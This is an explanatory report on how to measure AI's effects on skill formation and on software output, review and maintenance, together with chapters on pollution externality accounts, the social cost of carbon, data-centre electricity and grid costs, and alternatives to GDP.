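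Regular unaided work can provide the same information without a special experiment. In a probability course described in *What's Old Is New* (2026), students still handed in written homework, but their grades depended on how they did in small-group tutorials instead. The paper reports improved learning, measured by in-class exams. The control group's weekly sessions were optional, so extra time on the subject could explain some of the improvement.

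Contests that forbid AI can help show how well programmers perform without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice website that doesn't prevent people from using AI. For most users, practice records that suggested heavier reliance on AI were associated with slower growth in skill. This was not the case for users who had taken part in elite contests, perhaps because they used AI to support their practice rather than replace it. Two people with similar practice records can therefore have very different abilities.

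Fan proposes measuring skill formation separately from output. Companies have millions of records of people using AI, but these mostly show skilled workers using abilities they already have, which Fan calls the stock. They don't show whether anyone is becoming more capable.

Suppose a firm has 40 engineers who can find faults in AI-written code, and four retire each year. Normally, four juniors a year learn this skill and replace them. If AI does so much of the juniors' work that only one a year learns it, the firm will have 25 such engineers after five years. Its output could rise throughout that time because the remaining experts work faster with AI.

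To detect this kind of change, Fan would ask people for permission to link their chatbot records to their results on tests taken without AI. They would take one test beforehand, one soon afterwards and one after a longer delay. Some questions would be of a new kind, to check whether people had learned more than a set of answers. A parallel experiment would randomly vary whether the AI gives people answers, hints, feedback on their attempts or an evaluation of those attempts. Fan found no public evidence on whether AI companies' existing learning modes improve learning, but Google's trial in Sierra Leone, which used Gemini's Guided Learning mode, provides some.

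The effects of everyday AI use may be only 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,600 people per group, and more if many of them are in the same classes. Fan's own attempt to use existing records from 181 students failed. The students scored higher on assignments with AI than on exams without it, but assignments and exams differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to AI.

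Linking students' conversations to their test results could also turn into surveillance. Fan would have researchers keep the records, withhold them from the teachers who give grades, and ban their use in discipline. Students who feared punishment might copy from another chatbot instead, and the records would not include the behaviour the study was meant to measure.

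## Software written with AI: output counts, review work and maintenance

Even a firm whose programmers keep all their skills can misjudge what AI does for it, because firms usually measure programmers' output by counting things. The crudest count is lines of code. Another is commits, which are saved sets of related changes, each with a short description. A third is pull requests, in which programmers ask colleagues to review finished work and merge it into the project's main code. Many teams also count the tasks they close, such as bug reports marked as fixed. Releases, the numbered versions that teams occasionally package for people to install, can also be counted.

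AI makes most of these things faster to produce, but counting them doesn't measure how much review and maintenance they need or whether anyone uses them. Suppose a feature takes 20 hours to write by hand and 8 hours with AI. The AI version takes a colleague two extra hours to review, and its code is harder to follow, so maintenance takes an extra hour every month. The firm counts one pull request either way. The programmer saves 12 hours, but the extra review and maintenance cancel that saving within ten months. If hardly anyone uses the feature, most of the work was wasted, however quickly it was done.

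### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

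Some of this increase came from changes that affected everyone at the company. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they attributed a gain of about 46% to AI. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact figure is uncertain.

There was little sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces, which a target like this encourages. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and developers were active on only about one more day a month. However, AI may simply write wordier code, and the researchers had no data on what the extra code achieved.

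Reviewing changed much more. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these percentages to the growing total, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before the order | April 2026 |
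|---|---|---|
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that went through with no human review rose ninefold. AI reviewers checked most of them, and the share of all pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84% by the end. Whether the company lost anything depends largely on how good the AI reviewers were, which the study did not measure.

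Reviewers in open-source projects are often volunteers, and *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes their time as a limited shared resource. Someone who submits AI-written code without checking it raises their own contribution count, while a reviewer may spend an evening finding out that the code doesn't work. This externality seems fairly common. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 26% of reviewers called low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a major problem. Code review has also been a way to teach junior colleagues, and 62% of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) agreed that it now offers less opportunity for this.

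### What a low reversion rate can miss

Programmers revert a change when they undo it, usually because it broke something. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The study by He and colleagues also found that programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it can't rule out slower damage.

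As a proxy for quality, a reversion rate mainly picks up faults that people notice soon. Suppose an AI tool writes a second function for converting currencies because it overlooked the existing one. Both work, so nobody reverts anything. A year later someone changes the rounding rule in only one of them, and some invoices come out wrong. By then other code depends on both functions, so the team repairs the fault with a new pull request, which counts as more output. Bug fixes grew faster than any other type of pull request at the company, to 2.6 times the earlier number per developer. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

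The rate can also fall while the number of failures rises. Reverts per developer increased 1.4 times, but all pull requests increased 1.8 times, so reverts made up a smaller share of the total.

Other researchers measure how long lines of code last before someone changes them. This measure is ambiguous too, since code may survive because it is good or because people are afraid to change it. The result also depends heavily on the method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from AI agents that people supervised nearly always lasted at least as long as human code. In 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, the researchers found that people changed code from Devin, an agent that works on its own, sooner than human code. They found this in only three comparisons after allowing for the tendency of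 lines in the same project to change together.

### From code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies over 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the estimated effect of using three kinds of tool together: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

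| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who counted commits would report a gain of 180%, and one who counted releases would report 30%. People may adopt a tool just as they get busy, which would exaggerate its measured effect. The researchers checked for this by looking at two products without AI. Commits showed no lasting change after people adopted one product and rose 23% after they adopted the other, so the timing of adoption probably explains only a small part of the gain.

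The gains may shrink at later stages, where people still do much of the work. Suppose a team can write 10 features a week, review 12 and test 11, so it releases 10. AI then lets it write 30. The team can still review only 12 and test 11, so it releases 11. It writes three times as many features but releases only 10% more, and each week another 18 are left waiting for review.

Real teams have some slack, and the researchers fitted a gentler version of this to their data:

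increase at the next stage = (0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

A is the factor by which output grew at the previous stage, so A = 3 means that output tripled. Work arriving from that stage has a weight of 0.75, and people's effort at the current stage has a weight of 0.25. The exponent of −3 means that extra code is a poor substitute for reviewers' time. If the amount of code triples, output rises to 1.53 times its original level at the next stage, 1.30 times at the one after and 1.19 times at the third. Unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%.

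More software releases do not necessarily mean more use. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the ratings that each month's new apps together received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, as did downloads of new Android apps. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

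Demirer and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that the extra apps have not helped consumers much, even by giving them apps that suit them better. If monthly releases rose from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps reaching ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some people may have found an app they prefer without using more apps overall. New apps also need time to find users, and the data leave out software that companies write for themselves.

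### Projects that adopted Cursor

None of these counts shows whether the code is getting harder to work on. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this in 806 open-source projects. These projects had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers identified them by the settings files that Cursor users often save with their code, and compared them with 1,380 similar projects without such files, tracking both groups until August 2025.

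They measured quality with SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it. It issues warnings about possible faults and calculates a complexity score meant to reflect how hard the code is for a person to understand.

| Measure | Average change after adoption | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | +55% in the first month, no clear gain after the second |
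| Lines added | +29% | Three to five times as many in the first month, no clear gain after the second |
| Warnings | +30% | Stayed higher |
| Complexity | +42% | Stayed higher |

Someone who evaluated Cursor after a month would have seen a large gain in speed, while the added complexity was still there months later.

Much of the added complexity came from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for each project's size and growth rate, they found that adopting Cursor raised complexity by about 9% and had no clear effect on warnings. They also found that complexity slows later work, but they estimate it would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's boost to speed, so it can't be the main reason the boost faded. They think many developers got frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

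### Results with newer tools

These projects used the AI models of 2024 and 2025, which are now well out of date. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) repeated the analysis on 518 projects that began accepting pull requests from autonomous agents, mostly in mid-2025. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. Commits rose by 36% in projects that had not used AI before. In projects that already used AI editors, they rose by only 3%, which could be chance. Complexity was already rising in some projects before the agents arrived, so the agents may not have caused all of the increase.

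How a team sets up its agents may matter. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalyzed these data for projects that were new to AI. Complexity rose by 53% where the team had saved no written instructions for its AI tools, and by 27% where it had. Careful teams are more likely to write instructions, so the instructions may explain little of the difference.

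Laboratory tests can measure the effect on later work more directly. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from human developers' code for the earlier tasks and once from their own code. The share of tasks they solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code.

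Most of this loss came from mistakes the agents had already made. Two-thirds of the starting points they had built failed at least one test from an earlier task, and the agents could not see these tests. When their earlier code passed every test, they did about as well as when they started from the developers' code (a difference of +2.7 points, margin of error −0.5 to +6.1). Agents seem to leave behind hidden faults more than code that is hard to build on, at least over three steps in fairly small projects.

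*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) also found, this time with four leading models, that agents failed the next task more often when they built on agents' code than when they built on human code. Standard measures of maintainability explained little of the difference. Subtle differences in how the agents' code behaved were a clearer sign. The warnings and complexity scores in the Cursor study may therefore be weak indicators of how difficult later work will be.

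### Whether better models will shrink the cost

If most of the cost comes from hidden mistakes, models that make fewer mistakes should reduce it, and they may also repair code that earlier models wrote. A firm that accepts messy code this year could reasonably expect to clean it up more cheaply next year. Complexity scores were designed for human readers, so they matter less if an AI system maintains the code. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which human developers found code written with AI help no harder to extend.

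AI is also starting to help with the later stages of software development. Demirer's formula, fitted only to autocomplete, implies that agents working alongside programmers would raise releases by about 9%. The measured increase was 20%, probably because these agents also help prepare commits and pull requests.

AI review has not reliably saved people time so far. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. Contributors also submitted more work. This could change as AI reviewers improve, but people may keep submitting more code as review becomes easier.

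Three measurements would show whether the cost is really shrinking:

- **Time from request to working release.** This includes the wait for review and testing, which a count of commits leaves out.
- **Defects per user.** Defects per line would be misleading, because wordy code lowers the figure without making the product any more reliable.
- **Maintenance hours a year later.** Teams would record the time they spend repairing and changing each feature, including the time spent working out what the code does.

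The speed of pull requests and the share that get careful human review should be read together, because someone looking only at speed could wrongly conclude that a bottleneck has cleared. At the company with the doubling target, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merging or closing at the worst point in 2025. This figure later fell because more pull requests skipped careful human review, but those that got it still took longer than before the target.

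A firm could get a fairer answer by randomly assigning features to be built either with heavy AI use or with more human writing and review. A year later, it would compare the hours and defects for each group, including features that nobody uses. The AI models would have changed by then, so the result would apply to older tools, but it would show how much upkeep last year's code needs with this year's tools.

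## Electricity and pollution: accounts of costs that fall on others

When a power station burns coal, most of the damage falls on people who breathe the smoke. That damage doesn't appear in the station's accounts, and most of it doesn't appear in GDP either. An externality account puts a price on it.

### Pricing a tonne of pollution

The basic calculation is short:

external damage = tonnes emitted × damage per tonne

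The analyst then subtracts the total damage from the industry's value added, which is the value of its output minus the goods and services it buys from other firms. Suppose a power station sells $80 million of electricity a year and spends $40 million on coal and other supplies, so its value added is $40 million. It emits 10,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and each tonne does $5,000 of damage. The total damage is $50 million, so the adjusted value added is −$10 million.

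The damage per ton is hard to estimate, because a ton released upwind of a city harms far more people than a ton released in a desert. Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, estimated it separately for about 10,000 sources. Their computer model calculated how pollution spreads, how many people, crops and buildings it reaches, the harm it does them, and the monetary value of that harm. They ran the model with all American emissions for 2002, then added one ton of one pollutant at one source and ran it again. The increase in national damage was the price of that ton. Repeating this for six pollutants at every source gave about 60,000 prices.

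Some of this damage already lowers GDP. When smoke ruins a farmer's berries, for example, the loss appears under farming instead of electricity. If the smoke shortens her life, GDP leaves out the harm.

Muller and colleagues estimated that pollution from all industries caused $184 billion in damage a year. Coal-fired power stations caused $53.4 billion of it, 2.2 times their value added. About 94% of the coal damage came from early deaths, so the estimate depends heavily on how analysts count and value deaths.

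| Assumption | Coal damage as a multiple of value added |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.2 |
| Value of preventing a death cut from $6 million to $2 million | 0.8 |
| Value of preventing a death raised to $10 million | 3.6 |
| Fine particles almost three times as deadly | 4.8 |
| Deaths valued equally at all ages | 5.6 |

The ranking of industries hardly changed under any of these assumptions, so the account is much better for identifying which industries do the most damage for their size than for measuring how much damage they do.

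A ratio above one doesn't mean a country should close the industry. Sewage works had a ratio of 4.7, but the fees they charge probably understate what clean water is worth. For coal, the ratio suggests that the limits on pollution were too loose. Muller and colleagues estimate that an efficient limit on sulphur dioxide would have cut the damage by about $30 billion, at a much smaller cost to the power companies.

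Later accounts show large improvements. Stanford University describes a study that estimated American air pollution damage fell 20% in six years, to $790 billion in 2014, or about 5% of GDP. That total is higher than the 2011 paper's, but the two studies use different methods and prices, so it doesn't mean pollution got worse. Muller's *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the US Economy* estimates that damage fell from roughly 30% of output after the Second World War to under 10% in 2016.

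Subtracting damage also changes the growth rate. If GDP quadruples from 100 to 400 while damage rises from 30 to 40, GDP minus damage grows more than fivefold, from 70 to 360. Muller found that GDP grew faster than the adjusted figure before the Clean Air Act of 1970 and more slowly afterwards. GDP growth alone therefore leaves out much of what the Act achieved.

The improvement has not been steady. Clay and Muller found that fine particle pollution increased in 2017 and 2018. They associate the increase with 9,700 additional deaths in 2018, a loss of $89 billion at the value usually placed on a life.

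The United States still has no official account of this kind. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, began developing environmental accounts in 1994, but Congress stopped the work.

### Discounting delayed damage

Soot does most of its harm within a few years, but carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries. Analysts discount the later damage to a present value:

present value = future damage ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

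| Discount rate | Present value of $1,000 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | $138 |
| 3% | $52 |
| 5% | $8 |
| 7% | $1 |

At a 7% discount rate, it isn't worth spending $2 today to prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now. The account includes the damage, but at that rate it hardly affects the total.

One argument for discounting is that money can earn a return. At 2% a year, $138 grows to about $1,000 in a century, so spending $200 now to prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now looks wasteful, because we could invest $138 instead and compensate the victims in full. But this helps the victims only if someone sets the money aside and later generations hand it over. It also assumes that money can make up for the damage.

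Another argument is that people in the future will probably be richer, so losing a dollar will hurt them less. Economists often build the rate from these parts:

discount rate = pure time preference + (η × growth in income per person)

Here η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With income growth of 2% a year, an η of 1 and zero pure time preference, the discount rate is 2%. Raising pure time preference to 1% raises the discount rate to 3%, which cuts the $138 to $52.

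Pure time preference gives a harm less weight only because it happens later. Critics say that a child's death in 2126 is as bad as a child's death today. Defenders reply that people do care more about the near future, and that giving every later generation equal weight could require enormous sacrifices from the present one. The growth argument is less controversial, but average incomes may rise while the damage falls on farmers in poor countries, who could still be poorer than the Americans whose emissions harmed them.

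### The official price of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will cause. American agencies have used it to judge rules, such as those on cars and power stations. Most of the official values below come from the journalist Lisa Friedman, and the interim one comes from Policy Interns (2025).

| Administration | Value per tonne |
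|---|---|
| Obama | $42 |
| First Trump | Under $5 |
| Biden, interim value | $51 |
| Biden, later value | $190 |
| Second Trump, since May 2025 | No standard value |

The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program attributes the first drop, in 2017, to a much higher discount rate and a decision to leave out damage in other countries. Climate science did not change enough that year to explain it. Guidance from 2003 gave officials some support for both choices. According to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*, the guidance told agencies to use rates of 3% and 7% and to consider domestic effects. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and if every country counted only the damage within its own borders, each would do too little to cut emissions.

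In a May 2025 memo, the White House told agencies to stop using the social cost of carbon unless the law requires it. It predicted that such cases would be "few to none", according to Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025).

In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, saying this would make Americans up to $1 trillion better off over 25 years. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles alone will cost society at least $700 billion by 2050. The estimates differ partly because EPA gave climate damage no value, and partly because it counted only the first two and a half years of fuel savings from efficient vehicles, arguing that drivers dislike the technology that saves the fuel. Neither estimate includes local air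 pollution, so the $700 billion figure is probably incomplete.

### Prices for lives and nature

The $6 million in the 2011 account comes from studies of how much people want in return for small risks, not from a judgment of what a particular person is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $60 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $6 million to prevent one expected death.

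In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* (Hirji) reports the agency's explanation that its earlier figures gave the public a false sense of precision. EPA says it still considers health effects, and it will keep estimating emissions. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under Biden, replied that the agency could publish a range instead, as it had done before.

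The damage estimates are uncertain, and the Cato Institute argues that the link between fine particles and deaths has statistical weaknesses. The tests by Muller and colleagues don't address this objection, because none assumed that particles are less deadly than in the main estimate. But EPA still counts the industry's costs in dollars, and readers can easily take a blank next to a dollar figure to mean zero. Even the lowest damage estimate for coal, 0.8 times value added, comes to about $19 billion a year.

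The practical effect may be smaller than the headlines suggested. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that Congress wrote the Clean Air Act so that EPA sets pollution rules without weighing costs against a dollar value for health.

Many people object to any price on a life, and not only because such prices are imprecise. Poor people can't pay as much to avoid a risk, so a price based on what people pay could make it look efficient to pollute where they live. Muller and colleagues used the same values across the country, but they valued deaths by the years of life lost, which gives less weight to older people. They gave nature even less weight. Crops, timber, buildings, visibility and recreation together made up about 2% of the damage from coal, and a species that nobody pays to visit would have added nothing.

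The usual reply is that governments set a price even when they don't state one. If a ministry rejects a filter that costs $3 million for every death it prevents, it has valued each of those lives at less than $3 million. Publishing the number of deaths and the area of damaged forest next to the money total would let readers apply their own values, much as national dashboards of environmental indicators do.

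### One prompt and all the data centres

Data centres are the buildings that house the computers behind AI and most other online services. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television. Google's figure covers more than most earlier ones:

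| Part of the system | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Machines kept idle in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overheads | 0.02 |

An estimate that counted only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have been 0.10 Wh. The 0.24 Wh figure still excludes training the models, storing data, the external network and the user's own device, and it covers only text.

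Google chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort an average. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but the demanding prompts still use electricity. Suppose 90 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and 10 use 10 Wh each. Multiplying the median of 0.24 Wh by 100 prompts gives 24 Wh, while the actual total is about 122 Wh.

According to Elsworth and colleagues, the median energy used per prompt fell 33-fold in a year, mostly through better models and software. Total consumption can still rise. If each prompt uses a thirty-third as much energy but people send 50 times as many, the total rises by about half. Cheaper answers also encourage companies to put AI into more products and let it work longer on each request.

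Data centres' total electricity use is growing quickly. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Its main forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. These figures cover all kinds of computing except cryptocurrency mining.

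At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, 192 TWh would be enough for 800 trillion prompts, or about 270 a day for everyone on Earth. Typical text prompts must therefore account for very little of the total. The figure is useful to people worried about the energy their own Gemini prompts use, but it is almost no help in planning a power grid.

The method used for coal gives a rough estimate of the climate damage. Electricity from the grids that supply Google's data centres produced an average of 345 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2024. If that average applied to all American data centres, their 192 TWh of electricity would produce about 66 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The damage would be $12.6 billion at $190 a tonne, $3.4 billion at $51, and about $0.3 billion at $5. With no official value per tonne, the damage doesn't appear in the government's calculations.

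This leaves out local air pollution, which depends on the fuel. In the 2011 account, damage excluding carbon dioxide was 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for coal and about 0.1 cents for natural gas. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a finding that a third of planned data centres would have their own power supply, mostly gas. A full account would also need to include the value that data centres add, much of which appears in the accounts of the companies that use them.

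Water use has to be counted locally because the same amount could matter a great deal in a dry valley and very little beside a large river. Google's data centres evaporate an average of 1.15 litres for each kilowatt-hour their computers use, or 0.26 millilitres for the median prompt. Consumer Reports cites an estimate that a typical very large data centre might use 100 megawatts. At Google's rate, computers drawing that much all day would need about 2.8 million litres of cooling water. Google says its new data centres in the driest areas will normally use air cooling.

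### Local emissions and purchased certificates

Companies can report the emissions from their electricity in two ways. A location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. A market-based figure gives the company credit for clean electricity it has paid for, often through certificates that a wind or solar farm issues for each unit it generates.

Suppose a data centre uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. It then buys certificates for 80 million kilowatt-hours from a distant wind farm. Its market-based emissions include only the remaining 20 million kilowatt-hours, so they are 8,000 tonnes, although the local power stations burn as much fuel as before.

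If the data centre's money got the wind farm built, the purchase may have helped the climate by replacing coal or gas power elsewhere. If the wind farm was already running and would have sold its power anyway, the purchase cut reported emissions by 32,000 tonnes without cutting actual emissions. In either case, it did not reduce air pollution for people living near the gas plant that supplies the data centre at night.

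In 2024, Google's electricity caused an average of 345 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour when calculated by location and 94 after counting its electricity purchases. The electricity for the median prompt therefore caused about 0.083 grams by the first method and 0.023 by the second. Elsworth and colleagues use the second, market-based method. They say that by this measure, Google's total emissions from electricity fell between 2023 and 2024 while its electricity use grew.

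### Who pays for the grid

Data centres can raise or lower other people's electricity bills, because much of a bill pays for fixed costs such as power lines. An invented utility shows how:

| | Fixed costs | Electricity sold (million kWh) | Fixed cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $100 million | 1,000 | 10.0 cents |
| It uses spare capacity | $100 million | 1,250 | 8.0 cents |
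| It needs new equipment | $140 million | 1,250 | 11.2 cents |
| The utility builds the equipment, but the data centre never opens | $140 million | 1,000 | 14.0 cents |

Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* describes more detailed modelling that leads to the same conclusion. In that modelling, one very large new customer could cut everyone else's rates by about 6% or raise them by about 9%.

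Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that data centres lowered electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. They estimate that doubling data-centre capacity cut household prices by 3.5%. All three work for EPRI, the power industry's research institute. Data centres may choose places with cheap electricity, which could make a simple comparison of states misleading, so the researchers used the length of the interstate highways planned in each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow these roads and attract data centres, but the old road plan should have little other effect on today's prices once population and economic activity are taken into account.

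Watten and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for the much larger AI data centres now under construction. Watten told Fortune (2026) that prices could rise if utilities build for demand that never arrives. A working paper described in Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* covers 2020 to 2025 and finds a small increase for households, equal to $1.70 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

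A Cornell University study published in November 2026 compared who caused the cost of new grid infrastructure with who paid for it. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports the study's results for four large American grids in 2025. Data centres caused $8.25 billion of the costs and paid about $3 billion. Households caused just under $3.5 billion and paid more than $16 billion through their bills. The formulas that divide these costs rely on past consumption, which a data centre that hasn't opened yet doesn't have.

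Data centres therefore underpaid by about $5 billion, while households overpaid by more than $12 billion. Even if data centres had paid the missing $5 billion and all of it had gone to households, most of the household overpayment would have remained. The study also doesn't rule out a small average effect on bills, since new infrastructure is only one part of them.

An account should keep these payments separate from pollution damage. If a household pays $10 towards a data centre's power line, the data centre's owner saves $10, whereas nobody gains an equal amount when pollution causes an asthma attack.

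The industry has several replies. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) blames market rules that, in some regions, let forecasts of AI demand raise household bills before anyone has built the data centres. It adds that data centres can move some work to times or places with spare power. Kantra, in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*, reports that the Cornell researchers found potential in this, since cutting use during just 22 peak hours a year could avoid some costly upgrades. The researchers also estimate that each gigawatt of data centres could support about 15,000 jobs across the economy.

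In March 2026, seven large technology companies pledged to pay for the power and grid equipment their data centres need. Grist's *Data centers are straining the grid* notes that the pledge is voluntary and that the White House set up no system to check it.

### What companies have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document each model's energy consumption, which they can estimate from the computing power used if they don't know it. The requirement took effect for new models in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of some open-source models are exempt.

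Companies must give this document to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. The Act doesn't specify whether the figure must include everyday use as well as training, and it doesn't require companies to report water use or emissions from the local grid.

A separate EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires operators of all but small data centres to report their energy and water use every year. The EU's database publishes only combined figures, and operators report energy use for each data centre, not for each model. A regulator could therefore know how much energy a model took to train and how much a data centre used last year without knowing how much of that electricity was used to answer the model's users.

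## National progress: GDP, composite indices and the UN dashboard of 31 indicators

Pollution is one of many things that GDP leaves out. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026). Governments have since used GDP to judge welfare, much as he warned against.

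### What GDP counts

Statisticians can calculate GDP from what people spend on final goods and services:

GDP = household spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

GDP excludes unpaid work. Suppose two parents who look after their own children decide to mind each other's instead, each paying the other £100 a week. GDP rises by £200 a week, although the children get no more care than before. A free map on a phone also adds little or nothing to GDP directly, however many journeys it shortens.

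GDP includes some spending that only repairs harm. When the United Nations opened talks on the subject in May 2026, General Assembly president Annalena Baerbock said that road accidents and chemical disasters can raise GDP. The repairs and hospital care do add to GDP, but an accident can also lower it by keeping people off work.

GDP is still a useful measure of economic activity, and it comes out every quarter. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) credits growth with paying for schools and health systems, and with indirectly lengthening lives. But GDP can also grow without a lasting gain in health, or while wildlife declines. In Northern America, GDP per person rose from about $43,000 to $54,000 in the first two decades of this century, while healthy life expectancy rose by more than a year and then fell back to its starting level of just under 67.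 In eastern Africa, GDP per person grew from $509 to $846 in the decade or so to 2014, while an index of how much of the original wildlife remains fell from 73% to 68%.

Correcting for omissions can make a country look better. *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe* (Brosio and Giovannini, 2026) cites official British figures in which output per hour grew by 7.2% between 2005 and 2018. Counting unpaid work at home raises the growth to 8.7%, and counting the fall in climate damage raises it to 9.9%.

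### Accounts of what is left for later

GDP measures what a country produces in a year without subtracting what it uses up in the process. "Gross" means that statisticians don't subtract even the wear on machines and roads. Similarly, a farmer who sells his topsoil has a higher income that year, but the income figure doesn't show that he can't do it again.

A capital account records what is left. Economists usually distinguish four kinds of capital: produced (such as buildings and machines), human (skills and health), social (trust and cooperation) and natural (forests, soil, minerals and a stable climate). The account multiplies the change in each stock by a price and adds up the results:

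change in wealth = sum of (change in each stock × value of one unit of it)

Here is an invented country in a year when its GDP grew by 5%:

| Change during the year | Value |
|---|---|
| New factories, roads and machines | +$20 billion |
| Wear and tear on the old ones | −$8 billion |
| Skills gained through education | +$6 billion |
| Timber, soil and ore used up | −$22 billion |
| Change in wealth | −$4 billion |

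The country is sustaining part of this year's consumption by running down assets that later generations could have used. If it had spent another $5 billion of its ore income on schools, and this had created skills worth $5 billion, its wealth would have grown slightly. Population growth matters too, because if total wealth grows by 1% and the population by 2%, wealth per person falls.

Most of the difficulty is in setting the prices. Machines have a market price, but a wetland usually doesn't, so analysts have to estimate what it will be worth to people decades from now. That makes the result sensitive to the discount rate, as with carbon.

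Adding everything up in money also implies that one kind of capital can replace another. If a country destroys mangroves worth $5 billion and builds a port worth $6 billion, the account shows a gain of $1 billion. This may be reasonable for one stretch of coast, but if the mangroves were the last protection against storms, the port may be a poor substitute, and the mangroves' estimated price may not have risen enough to reflect that. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls this a "sustainability mirage". It wants both capital accounts and physical measures, such as greenhouse gas emissions, which the value of a new motorway can't offset.

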